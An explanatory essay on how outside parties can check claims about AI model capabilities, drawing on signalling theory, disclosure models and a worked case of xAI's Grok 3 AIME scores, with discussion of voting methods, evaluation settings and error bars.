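# Verifiable and unverifiable claims of AI capability

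## What a capability claim is and who needs to check it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do a particular task to a stated standard under stated conditions. Companies that develop AI models make such claims in product launches, research papers and speeches, and so do states with their own AI programmes. Anyone with an internet connection can test some of these claims on the day they appear. Others concern a model that nobody outside the company has used, so outsiders have only the company's word.

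Developers often leave out parts of that definition. On 29 September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience of developers in San Francisco that the company now had "an AI research intern". According to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026), Altman's colleague Tejal Patwardhan added that OpenAI's models now finish more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. Earlier that month OpenAI had defined an intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some long enough to keep an experienced researcher busy for days. The claim therefore includes a task and something like a standard, but no model, and the figure of one third depends on which tasks OpenAI counted. Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI had chosen the target, defined it, done the measuring and announced success. These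 gaps don't make the claim false, but they leave a doubtful outsider with nothing to test.

The claim has to be about a particular task because ability at one task, such as mathematics, is a poor guide to ability at another, such as running a laboratory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of AI systems as "jagged" because, at the start of 2026, the leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

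A model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which sends a customer's questions to the developer's machines and returns the answers. An unreleased model isn't available even through an API, so only the developer and anyone it chooses can run it. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a model can do. A developer can run a benchmark itself or bring in an evaluator, a separate body that tests the model and reports the result. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute are evaluators.

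### Who acts on a claim

Rivals, meaning competing developers or states that may change their own efforts in response to a claim, have the most complicated decision to make. A company convinced that a competitor's model could do a third of its researchers' day-long tasks might move staff and computing power toward the same goal, or hurry out a release it had meant to delay. It might also decide that it could not catch up and look for a partner or an agreement. To choose among these options, it needs to know whether the model works, how large the competitor's lead is, and how long that lead will last. The competitor has reasons to exaggerate both the size of the lead and its duration.

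A government usually has to decide whether to intervene. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, officials may want those flaws fixed before the model goes on sale, or may want to test it first. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave a country exposed. Officials can make this choice with less guesswork when they can check a capability claim for themselves. An uncheckable claim may make the choice harder, since it causes alarm without showing how much is warranted.

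Customers can check capability claims more easily than investors can. Once a model is on sale, a firm that wants software to process its invoices can try the model on last month's invoices, and it doesn't need to know whether the model beats a competitor's at geometry. Investors often have to decide before the release, because much of what they pay for is what the company will be able to sell next year. A claim about an unreleased model may be the best information they have, and if true, it would justify investing more or paying a higher price per share.

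The consequences of a mistake also differ by audience. A customer who believes a false claim loses a subscription fee and some time. A rival that makes the same mistake may spend a year researching the wrong problem, and a government that dismisses a true claim may fail to prepare its computer systems.

### How much outsiders get to see

A claim is verifiable if someone other than the claimant can test it with evidence the claimant does not control. Most claims are only partly verifiable, and the degree depends largely on what the developer lets outsiders see.

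At the bottom of the scale, outsiders get only a statement. The claim about the research intern belongs here. Patwardhan's figure makes it more precise, but that does not help outsiders check it when they cannot see the tasks or the attempts.

One step up, the developer publishes selected outputs, such as a mathematical proof, a working program or a film of a robot. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it announced its Mythos model by showing results instead of releasing the model. Outsiders can often judge such outputs well. A mathematician can check a proof without access to the system that wrote it. In the same keynote, Patwardhan credited OpenAI's models with helping to solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and experts can check any solution that OpenAI publishes. But outsiders cannot see how the developer selected the outputs. Ten published successes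 might come from eleven attempts or from eleven thousand, and "helping" does not specify how much of the work people did.

With API access, outsiders can choose which questions to ask a model, as they do after an ordinary product launch. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Nobody can test that phrase as worded, but users could give the model their own work and compare the results with its predecessor's.

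Testing through an API still leaves some things hidden. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may involve several models and extra steps before and after them, so a tester learns what the whole service can do but may not learn which part produced the result. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that safety filters on a public service can mask a model's real ability, and that limits on the number of questions can stop testers from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. These obstacles matter less to a developer that wants to prove strength than to a regulator that wants to rule out danger, because success through the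 API shows that the model has the ability, while failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it.

The developer can also give an evaluator private access, often before release. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can only ask questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and lets the evaluator train the model further on its own data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the internals. Developers commonly report outside testing in launch documents, but the testing can be brief. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

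Everyone other than the evaluator still sees only a report, so doubt about the developer's honesty becomes doubt about the evaluator's access, skill and independence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance, and only at the fourth can the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. A sceptic who doesn't trust evaluators might reasonably rank private access for evaluators below a public API, which lets sceptics test the model themselves.

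At the top of the scale, the developer publishes the weights in an open-weight release, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model on any input, as often as they like, and keep the same version for as long as they need it. The developer can no longer filter the answers or quietly swap the model for another. People often call these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most such releases leave out the training data and the training process. Outsiders can therefore use the weights to test what a model can do, but not to confirm how the developer made it or what the training cost.

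### Why proof is expensive

Each step up the scale shows more about the model to outsiders, including rivals. The central difficulty in proving a capability is that evidence good enough to convince a competitor may also help that competitor catch up. A proof's secrecy loss is the advantage the claimant gives up by revealing this information.

The loss takes a different form at each step. Through an API, a rival can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, which is known as distillation. Grey-box access is riskier. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers used a model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and design. With white-box access, a determined tester might recover some of the weights themselves. An evaluator that works for several companies can also unintentionally pass know-how between them. Publishing the weights gives away the most,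 and the developer cannot undo it.

Even a small leak can matter when leads are short. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If a leak saves a competitor three months, the claimant loses at least a quarter of a lead of that length.

Charnock and colleagues are fairly optimistic that developers can contain these risks. An evaluator can study a model's internals through a restricted interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Contracts can forbid disclosure, and the most sensitive documents can stay in a guarded room. These precautions suit audiences that will accept the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence, as governments and investors often will. A rival has more reason to suspect an evaluator that its competitor selected, and rivals are also the people the claimant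 most wants to keep from seeing the evidence.

### Where the phrase "verifiable claims" comes from

The phrase "verifiable claims" entered AI policy through a different problem, which was how to tell whether AI organisations followed their own ethical principles. By the end of the 2010s dozens of them had published such principles, but outsiders had no good way to check whether they were followed. In April 2019 people from universities, AI companies and civil society met at a workshop in San Francisco to discuss trust in AI development. A year later *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which had 59 authors, proposed that developers move beyond principles to claims that others could check. It defined verifiable claims as statements precise enough to be falsifiable, where evidence and argument can show how likely they are to be true.

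Nearly all of the paper's sample claims are promises about conduct, such as a developer's promise to follow its own rules on the use of data or never to sell a system intended to cause harm. Its ten recommendations include outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, security features in chips, and better accounting of computing power. The paper's main answer to commercial secrecy is auditing, in which an auditor sees private material and tells the public whether the developer's claims hold up.

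*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives the example of a developer who wants to know whether competitors will follow good practice or cut corners to get ahead. If the answer is reassuring, both companies can be careful without falling behind, so both gain from an honest check. Proof that one company has a capability may instead be bad news for its rival, who may respond by working faster.

It also takes less evidence to prove that a model can do a task than to prove that a company has kept a promise never to do something. The promise covers everything the company does, for years, and one concealed lapse breaks it, so an auditor has to search widely and can never be quite sure of having looked everywhere. The model only has to succeed at the task under the conditions stated, and an outsider with a well-designed test might settle that in an afternoon. A claim that a model *cannot* do something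 dangerous is harder to prove. As with the promise, no one can be sure the search was complete, because a better tester might succeed where the last one failed.

Inspectors under a weapons treaty try to confirm that a state has held back, whereas a developer proving a capability is doing something closer to a public weapons test. According to an appendix on arms control, states that cannot check on each other may assume that the other side is secretly building the weapon, and start building it themselves. A vague boast about an unreleased model could similarly push a rival to build its own, even if the rival only half believes the boast.

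The paper also warns that narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than general ones, and that people tend to care about the general ones. The same trade-off applies to capability. An evaluator can establish that a model solved 80 of 100 programming tasks. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of the "AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and no score on a list of tasks would establish that. A rival or a minister who hears both claims still has to judge how far the narrow result supports the broad one.

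## Why some claims are believed and others discounted

A rival that hears a claim about an unreleased model knows that the claimant wants to look strong. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in hiring, finance and diplomacy, and have worked out when a listener has reason to change its mind. One simple set-up covers most of the cases below. A developer knows the strength of its own model, a number between 0 and 1. The rival knows only that every value is equally likely, so without further information its best estimate is 0.5. The developer's payoff is the rival's estimate, so the developer always prefers to look stronger.

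### When talk is cheap

Suppose the developer can only make statements, which are free to make and carry no penalty if false. Game theorists call this cheap talk. If writing "breakthrough" in a press release raised the rival's estimate to 0.8, and writing "steady progress" lowered it to 0.4, every developer would write "breakthrough", even one whose model had a strength of 0.1. A rival that understands this learns nothing from the word and keeps its estimate at 0.5. Different wording wouldn't help, because every developer would send whichever message led to the highest estimate. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a job applicant who tells an employer that he is a good worker.

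Unverifiable claims are more credible when overestimation would also hurt the speaker. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision that affects them both. They showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. The maximum number of intervals depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge.

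Suppose a developer wants a possible partner to estimate its strength at 0.1 above the truth, but no higher, because a partner that expected too much would give it work it could not do. Misses in either direction hurt it equally. Two words can then be informative, "modest" for strengths below 0.3 and "strong" for those above. The partner estimates 0.15 on hearing "modest" and 0.65 on hearing "strong". A developer at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference. Every weaker developer does better with "modest" and every stronger one with "strong", so neither has a reason to lie. If there were a third word, some developers would gain by overstating. If the developer wanted an exaggeration of only 0.01, up to seven words could be informative, and at 0.25 or more, no talk could be. Crawford and Sobel concluded that, in general, talk can be more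 informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later found mistakes in one of the proofs, but the theorem still holds.

A warning to a government can be more believable than a boast to investors if the warning invites restrictions that the developer would rather avoid. But investors hear the warning too. Anthropic's statements about the dangers of its Mythos model preceded what Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* calls "drastic action" by the American government. The article also discusses a cynic's question about why a company so worried about Mythos would release Fable, a related model, and then fight the government. If a developer gains more from impressing investors than it loses from alarming officials, it has reason to issue the warning whether or not it is true, so the warning is no more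 believable than a boast.

Even adversaries sometimes learn from what they tell each other. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) discusses a case in which Germany communicated its position through private diplomatic channels. German leaders did not stake their reputation before a domestic audience and made no explicit sacrifice, so the usual explanations for credible threats do not fit. One possible explanation is that the listener's reaction can harm the speaker. A state that reveals hostility may prompt its neighbour to arm, and a developer that boasts to a competitor may prompt it to work faster. If a developer would prefer a complacent competitor, a private boast is therefore at least a little informative.

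### Paying to be believed

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could distinguish applicants when all of them have reason to praise themselves. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education doesn't make workers more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half that, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least the required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups, because meeting it costs the more productive workers less than the extra pay and would cost the less productive workers more.

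A costly signal separates strong claimants from weak ones if sending it costs the strong less than the benefit of being believed and costs the weak more than that benefit. A signal that costs both the same does not separate them, however expensive it is.

A developer could meet Spence's condition with a guarantee. Suppose it sets up a fund and promises to pay customers 1% of it for every 1% of agreed tasks that its model fails. A strong model fails 5% of them and a weak one fails 40%. Looking strong is worth $100 million in contracts that customers sign before anyone knows the failure rate. If the fund is $500 million, a developer with a strong model expects to pay out $25 million and comes out $75 million ahead. A developer with a weak model would expect to pay out $200 million and lose $100 million, so it offers no guarantee. The guarantee is informative if the fund is between $250 million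 and $2 billion. With a smaller fund, a developer with a weak model would also profit from offering the guarantee, and with a larger one, even a developer with a strong model would lose money.

Spence pointed out that a market may not offer a signal of the right size. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, neither amount would separate the more productive workers in his model from the less productive ones. AI developers have a similar problem, since any developer can easily issue a press release, and a strong developer may lose more by publishing its model's weights than it would gain from being believed.

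A signal can also become routine and reveal nothing. In Spence's model, if employers assume the worst about anyone without a certificate and the certificate is cheap enough, both groups acquire one and nobody can safely go without. The tables of benchmark scores that developers publish at a launch may have partly become this kind of signal, since including one is normal and leaving one out looks suspicious. Even when signalling sorts people correctly, it can leave the more productive workers worse off. If the two groups are equal in size, an employer who could not tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5. When education separates them, the productive workers earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, which leaves them with less than 1.5.

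Spence's job applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, but AI developers announce models often enough to build one, typically every few months. If a company's past claims held up once customers had the model, the company can no longer change that record. Spence calls observable traits that can't be changed "indices", as distinct from signals, which people choose to send. I expect reputation to explain much of why claims in ordinary product launches are believed or discounted.

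A company's reputation protects listeners less when nobody will ever check the claim, or when a single claim is worth more to the company than that reputation.

A polished claim does not replace a track record. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, apply Spence's condition to what listed companies tell investors about AI. They argue that generative AI has made a sophisticated technical story almost as easy to produce for a firm without the technology as for a firm with it. They cite an estimate that American public companies' talk about AI diverged markedly from their observable investment in it in 10.8% of the company-quarters studied.

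### When silence looks like weakness

The claimant has so far been free to lie, but in 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models in which it cannot. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the information in this approach as verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot misstate it. Such information is called hard evidence, which a claimant without the capability could not produce at all.

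Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose strength lies between 0 and 1, can prove its exact strength for free. If every developer stayed silent, the rival would estimate 0.5, so any developer above 0.5 would do better to disclose. Those still silent would then be between 0 and 0.5, and the rival would lower its estimate of them to 0.25. Developers above 0.25 would then disclose, the estimate for silent developers would fall to 0.125, and so on. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only at zero, when the rival assumes that any silent developer has the lowest possible strength.

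The process stops earlier if disclosing reduces a developer's payoff, say by a fixed 0.1. If developers below some threshold stay silent, the rival's estimate of them is half the threshold. A developer exactly at the threshold gets the threshold minus 0.1 by disclosing and half the threshold by staying silent, and these are equal when the threshold is 0.2. Developers above 0.2 therefore disclose, and the rival puts the silent ones at 0.1 on average. Silence still suggests weakness, but the rival can no longer assume that a silent developer has the lowest possible capability.

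The result changes if disclosing takes away a share of the developer's strength. If that share is 30%, for example, a developer at the threshold keeps 70% of its strength by disclosing and half by staying silent, so it discloses. The developer just below it then does the same, and so on down to the weakest. This happens whenever the share is below one half. If the share is above one half, even the strongest developer would keep less than 0.5 by disclosing, but would be estimated at 0.5 if it stayed silent. Nobody discloses, and the rival learns nothing from silence.

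Proving a claim about an AI model probably involves both sorts of cost. An evaluator's fee is about the same whatever the result, but the loss of secrecy is likely to grow with the model's strength, because a better model contains more that rivals would like to copy. If disclosure has a fixed cost of 0.1 plus 25% of the developer's strength, the threshold rises to 0.4. If the share is 40% instead, the threshold reaches 1 and disclosure stops altogether. Small increases in the cost of openness can therefore end voluntary disclosure suddenly. Along similar lines, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) judges that voluntary information-sharing by AI companies will probably be insufficient for the American government as transparency becomes more costly.

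Unravelling also requires the rival to know that the developer could prove its strength. Suppose half of all developers have no proof, perhaps because they haven't run the test, and the rival cannot tell which half. A developer with proof of a low score can then stay silent and be mistaken for one without proof. In the running example, with free disclosure, developers with proof stay silent if their strength is below about 0.41. A rival can make this mistake less likely by finding out which tests a developer has already run.

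A developer may also be silent in public because it has convinced the people it cares about in private. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who can partly judge workers for themselves, and finds that some productive workers skip the signal and go to the better-informed employers. AI developers can similarly give private demonstrations. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman went to Washington to preview a new OpenAI model for officials and lawmakers before its release. An outsider who inferred weakness from the lack of public evidence that week would have been wrong. Some developers may even prefer to look weak, and in models where disclosure changes how hard a rival works, developers have other reasons to stay silent.

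### Four kinds of cost, and what they were for

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), brought the idea of costly signals into AI policy. CSET defines these as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down or fails to carry out a promise or threat. Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, was then on OpenAI's board, and Axios (2023) noted media reports that the paper was one source of tension between the board and Altman before the board removed him.

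The classification comes from the study of international crises. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished leaders who tie their hands, so that they would lose support at home if they backed down, from leaders who sink costs, for example by mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that these signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what happens later. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of signal, which the examples below adapt to an announcement about a model.

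| Kind of cost | When the claimant pays | Does the bill depend on the outcome? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the claimant pays only if it fails to deliver | A promise of refunds if the model misses a stated score |
| Sunk | Now | No | Construction of a testing laboratory |
| Instalment | Later | No | A commitment to fund outside tests every quarter |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the claimant recovers the cost if it delivers | A deposit that an evaluator returns if the model passes |

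CSET's examples are mostly about conduct, such as public commitments to test models and investment in interpretable models. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also raises the choice of whether to "conceal or reveal" AI capabilities, and adds that the choice of channel matters. But its main subject is how a state or company shows its intentions, which is a different problem from showing what its model can do.

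A cost or penalty can make a stated intention credible by changing the sender's incentives. A leader who will lose office by backing down, for example, has a new reason to stand firm. But no penalty can give a model an ability it lacks, so it can support a capability claim only by discouraging developers with weak models from making one. For that to work, those developers must stand to lose more than developers with strong models. Refunds and returnable deposits meet this condition, provided that someone eventually runs the test. Spending on a laboratory does not, because the laboratory costs the same whichever model the developer puts in it. Quarterly tests partly meet the condition, because they cost every developer the same amount but also expose a weak developer to a series of embarrassing results.

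In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either of his two kinds of signal, though he acknowledged that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case. Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each participant read about a country that had threatened war over a piece of territory and had accepted no cost, a low cost or a high cost, then rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. High costs made the threat more credible with all four kinds of signal, but low costs did so only when they were reducible, which is mildly encouraging for deposits. But the participants were judging a fictional country's resolve, and a competitor's engineers may react differently when judging a model.

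Capability is easier to signal than intent in one respect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies a "type shift" problem, which is that a government's aims can change after it sends the signal. A fixed set of weights does not change in this way, although a developer can replace the model it serves. The paper's "power shift" problem applies more directly to capability claims. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to an actor that expects enormous gains from power later. Similarly, a developer that expects a bold claim to bring in enough money to build the promised model may regard the penalty for being caught as a business expense.

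The difference between intention and capability is clearest when a company holds a model back. CSET treated Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude as an instalment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible, because the company gave up future revenue. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the decision lost the company the lead in consumer AI. Withholding a model is a poor signal of its strength, however, because a developer with an excellent model gives up far more by not selling it than a developer without one, which has nothing to give up.

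Anthropic announced Mythos without releasing it, which raised the same difficulty. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page system card describing the model and its test results. Pouladian (2026), in *The Compute Confession*, argued that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it was short of hardware to run it. If so, Anthropic gave up less by withholding the model than the safety explanation implied, and the decision was weaker evidence of restraint. Neither explanation establishes how capable Mythos was. The better evidence came from the selected technology companies that Anthropic allowed to use it.

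### Spending, publication and access

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, suggests asking how hard a signal would be to send without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Rosenstock was writing about whether developers benefit society, but the question is also useful for sorting evidence of capability.

Spending is a fairly easy signal to fake, because a $10 billion data centre costs $10 billion whether the buyer's models are good or bad. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* uses "burned money" for pure waste whose cost does not vary with the sender's private information, unlike the cost of Spence's kind of signal. A data centre is not pure waste. It has some value as a signal because it is a reducible cost, which a developer with a good product can recover from customers and one with a bad product may not. But the spending is evidence only of what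 the developer expects to sell, and an overconfident developer will spend as freely as a capable one. Wen and Guo check companies' claims against patents, hiring, research budgets and computing equipment, which are harder to fabricate than words. These records can expose a firm that has made no serious effort, but they cannot show that the effort produced a working model.

How much a publication proves depends on what is published. A paper that describes a method and reports a score is close to cheap talk until somebody reproduces the result, though a false score puts the developer's reputation at risk. A correct mathematical proof is hard evidence that somebody or something found it. Published weights are hard evidence of what the model can do, but they are a bad costly signal, because the owner of a strong model loses more by giving it away than the owner of a weak one. Observers believe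 an open-weight release because of how the model performs, and the developer's sacrifice adds little. That sacrifice is why strong developers may decline to publish, as in the example where disclosure took more than half of a developer's strength.

Access works in the same way. When outsiders choose fresh questions and the model answers them, a developer without the capability can't easily fake the result unless people or another system secretly produce the answers. The strength of this evidence doesn't depend on how much the answers cost to serve. But access is hard evidence only for uses the developer doesn't restrict. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a provision in the system card for Anthropic's Fable, under which the service would silently degrade the model's behaviour if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. A competing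 developer is especially likely to try that use, and would learn little from poor results about what Anthropic's own researchers could do with the unrestricted model.

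## Restating an announcement so that it can be tested

In February 2025, *Grok 3 Beta*, an announcement from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, introduced a model with "superior reasoning" and "leading performance across both academic benchmarks and real-world user preferences". To test those phrases, an outsider would first have to decide what counts as reasoning, which benchmarks matter and which other models to compare. But the announcement also reported that Grok 3 (Think), a version that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

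A testable claim specifies the model version, the task, the test set, the elicitation, the number of attempts, the scorer and the margin of error. Elicitation is everything the tester does to draw out the model's best performance, such as wording the prompt, choosing which tools the model may use and setting how much computing time it gets. A claimant can supply these details before publishing, and a sceptic can use the same list to find what is missing.

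| Field | What xAI published | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Grok 3 (Think), still in training | A dated version that stays available |
| Task | Competition mathematics | Nothing more, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| Test set | AIME 2025 | Which of the year's two papers, and the exact text of the questions |
| Elicitation | "Our highest level of test-time compute" | The prompt, any tools, and the limit on the length of the reasoning |
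| Attempts | 64 per question, counting the most common answer | The score for single attempts, which xAI gave separately |
| Scorer | xAI | The model's answers, so that others can mark them |
| Margin of error | None | A range, which is wide for so few questions |

xAI could have written that the version of Grok 3 (Think) dated 19 February 2025, working without tools, got 28 of the 30 questions on AIME 2025 right when only its most common answer out of 64 counted, and averaged 77.3% on single attempts. Even this sentence contains two guesses. xAI did not mention tools, and each of the two papers has 15 questions, so 93.3% could mean 28 out of 30 or 14 out of 15.

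The rewritten claim covers far less than "superior reasoning", but a rival with access to the model could check it by rerunning the test. xAI was still training the model, so without the date, a tester who got a lower score a month later could not tell whether xAI had exaggerated or the model had changed.

### One attempt or sixty-four

The number of attempts caused a public argument within days. xAI called its method "cons@64" (consensus at 64). The model answers each question 64 times, and the tester marks only the most common answer.

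Suppose a model takes a ten-question test. It always gets seven questions right and one wrong. On each of the other two it is right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. Its average score on single attempts is 78%. If it makes 64 attempts at each question and submits its most common answer, the right answer to each of those two questions should come up about 26 times, far more often than any one wrong answer, so the same model scores 90%. This kind of voting can also lower a score, because when a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, voting selects the wrong answer.

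According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI had compared its own models' voting scores (93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini) with a single-attempt score of 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini 82%, both below o3-mini. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix found this only partly accurate. OpenAI had also published a chart that mixed the two methods, but it used voting for its older model, to show that the newer one scored higher even on single attempts.

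xAI had disclosed the method and the lower scores, so the numbers themselves weren't false. The misleading part was the comparison. A fair chart would have compared votes with votes or single attempts with single attempts, and which of these is more useful depends on the reader. A customer who pays for each answer will rarely buy 64 of them. A rival that wants to know the most a model can do may care more about the vote, provided that it also knows the cost. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how much computing each bar on the charts represented.

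xAI also had a better claim available. *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that in its usual mode Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini's high setting on three other tests, including the previous year's AIME, though models may have seen those older questions in training.

### Settings that move the score

Less visible choices, such as a model's effort setting, can matter as much as the number of attempts. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran many companies' models on new mathematics contests under the same rules, averaging the scores from four attempts per question. On AIME 2025, o3-mini scored 48.3% at low effort, 76.7% at medium and 86.7% at high, so a claim that omits the setting could be off by 38 points. They also independently confirmed xAI's lower, single-attempt figure for Grok 3 mini, with an almost identical score of 81.7%.

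In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested small open-weight models derived from DeepSeek's R1, changing one seldom-reported setting at a time. When they repeated a test with identical settings and 64 answers per question, the score changed by at most 1.4 points. Using different versions of the AIME questions, some of which left out the description of a diagram, changed it by up to 3.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, reordering the options or moving the correct answer usually changed the score by more than five points. The models tended to score higher when the correct answer came first, which is where some testing software always puts it.

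The random seed, a number that sets the model's random word choices, had an especially large effect. Single runs of one model on AIME 2025 ranged from 43.3% to 70%, or from 13 to 21 correct answers out of 30. A developer who ran the test several times and published the best run would be reporting a real result that few others could reproduce. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting an average over many runs, with a confidence interval, instead of the best score. They tested small models, and larger ones may vary less, but a claimant can check by rerunning the test.

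### The margin of error

Even with every setting fixed, a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that.

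If a model gets 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. With the same score on only 30 questions, the length of a full AIME, the margin is 14 points. For a score of 28 out of 30, the simple formula gives an upper limit above 100%, and a corrected version gives a range of roughly 79% to 98%.

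Comparisons need more care because both scores contain error. Suppose a competitor's model gets 84% on the same 500 questions. The margin of error on the difference is 4.8 points, so the four-point lead could be due to chance. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, since they usually have trouble with many of the same ones. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the margin shrinks to 3.4 points and the lead is statistically significant. This calculation requires each model's result on every question. Publishing which questions a model answered correctly reveals little about how it works, so it is an easy way to strengthen a claim.

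The formula gives too small a margin when questions come in related groups. One test that Miller examined contains the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and its true standard error was almost twice the formula's figure. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was three times the formula's figure.

In the Grok 3 dispute, the five-point gap between o3-mini and Grok 3 mini could easily be chance, since Balunovic and colleagues give margins of 6.1 points for o3-mini and 6.9 for Grok 3 mini. Even those margins are probably too narrow for predicting results on new questions, because they are calculated as if four answers to each of 30 questions were 120 independent results. If a model answered the same question the same way every time, there would be only 30 independent results, and o3-mini's margin would be 12 points. Even with the voting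 removed, AIME alone could not establish which of the two smaller models was better.

### From the test to the job

A high score with a small margin of error shows that a model would probably do well on more questions of the same kind, but not that it can do a job. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests asking exactly what the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match.

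The brief distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which is too abstract to measure that way. A good score for arithmetic accuracy, a criterion, supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but it does very little to support a claim about the model's intelligence, a construct. Stanford HAI cites GPQA as a respected test that people often use to support inflated claims. A high score shows that a model can pick the right answers to hard science questions, while a claim of "graduate-level reasoning" suggests that it could also do much of what a graduate student does.

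In testing, "validity" means how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, and specialists divide it into several kinds. OpenAI's claim to have an AI research intern shows how they differ. Content validity depends on whether the tasks cover the job. An intern has to run experiments and also notice when an instruction makes no sense, which a set of well-defined day-long tasks may not test. Criterion validity depends on whether higher scores go with a result people care about, such as hours saved for senior researchers. External validity depends on whether the result would hold elsewhere, for example in another company's code. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines construct validity as whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. This kind is the hardest to establish here, because people disagree about what research ability is.

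A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by making a narrower claim. "Completed 40 of 120 tasks that each took our researchers about a day" does not depend on a theory of research ability. If the developer publishes enough examples, readers can decide how closely those tasks resemble their own work.

### How published claims measure up

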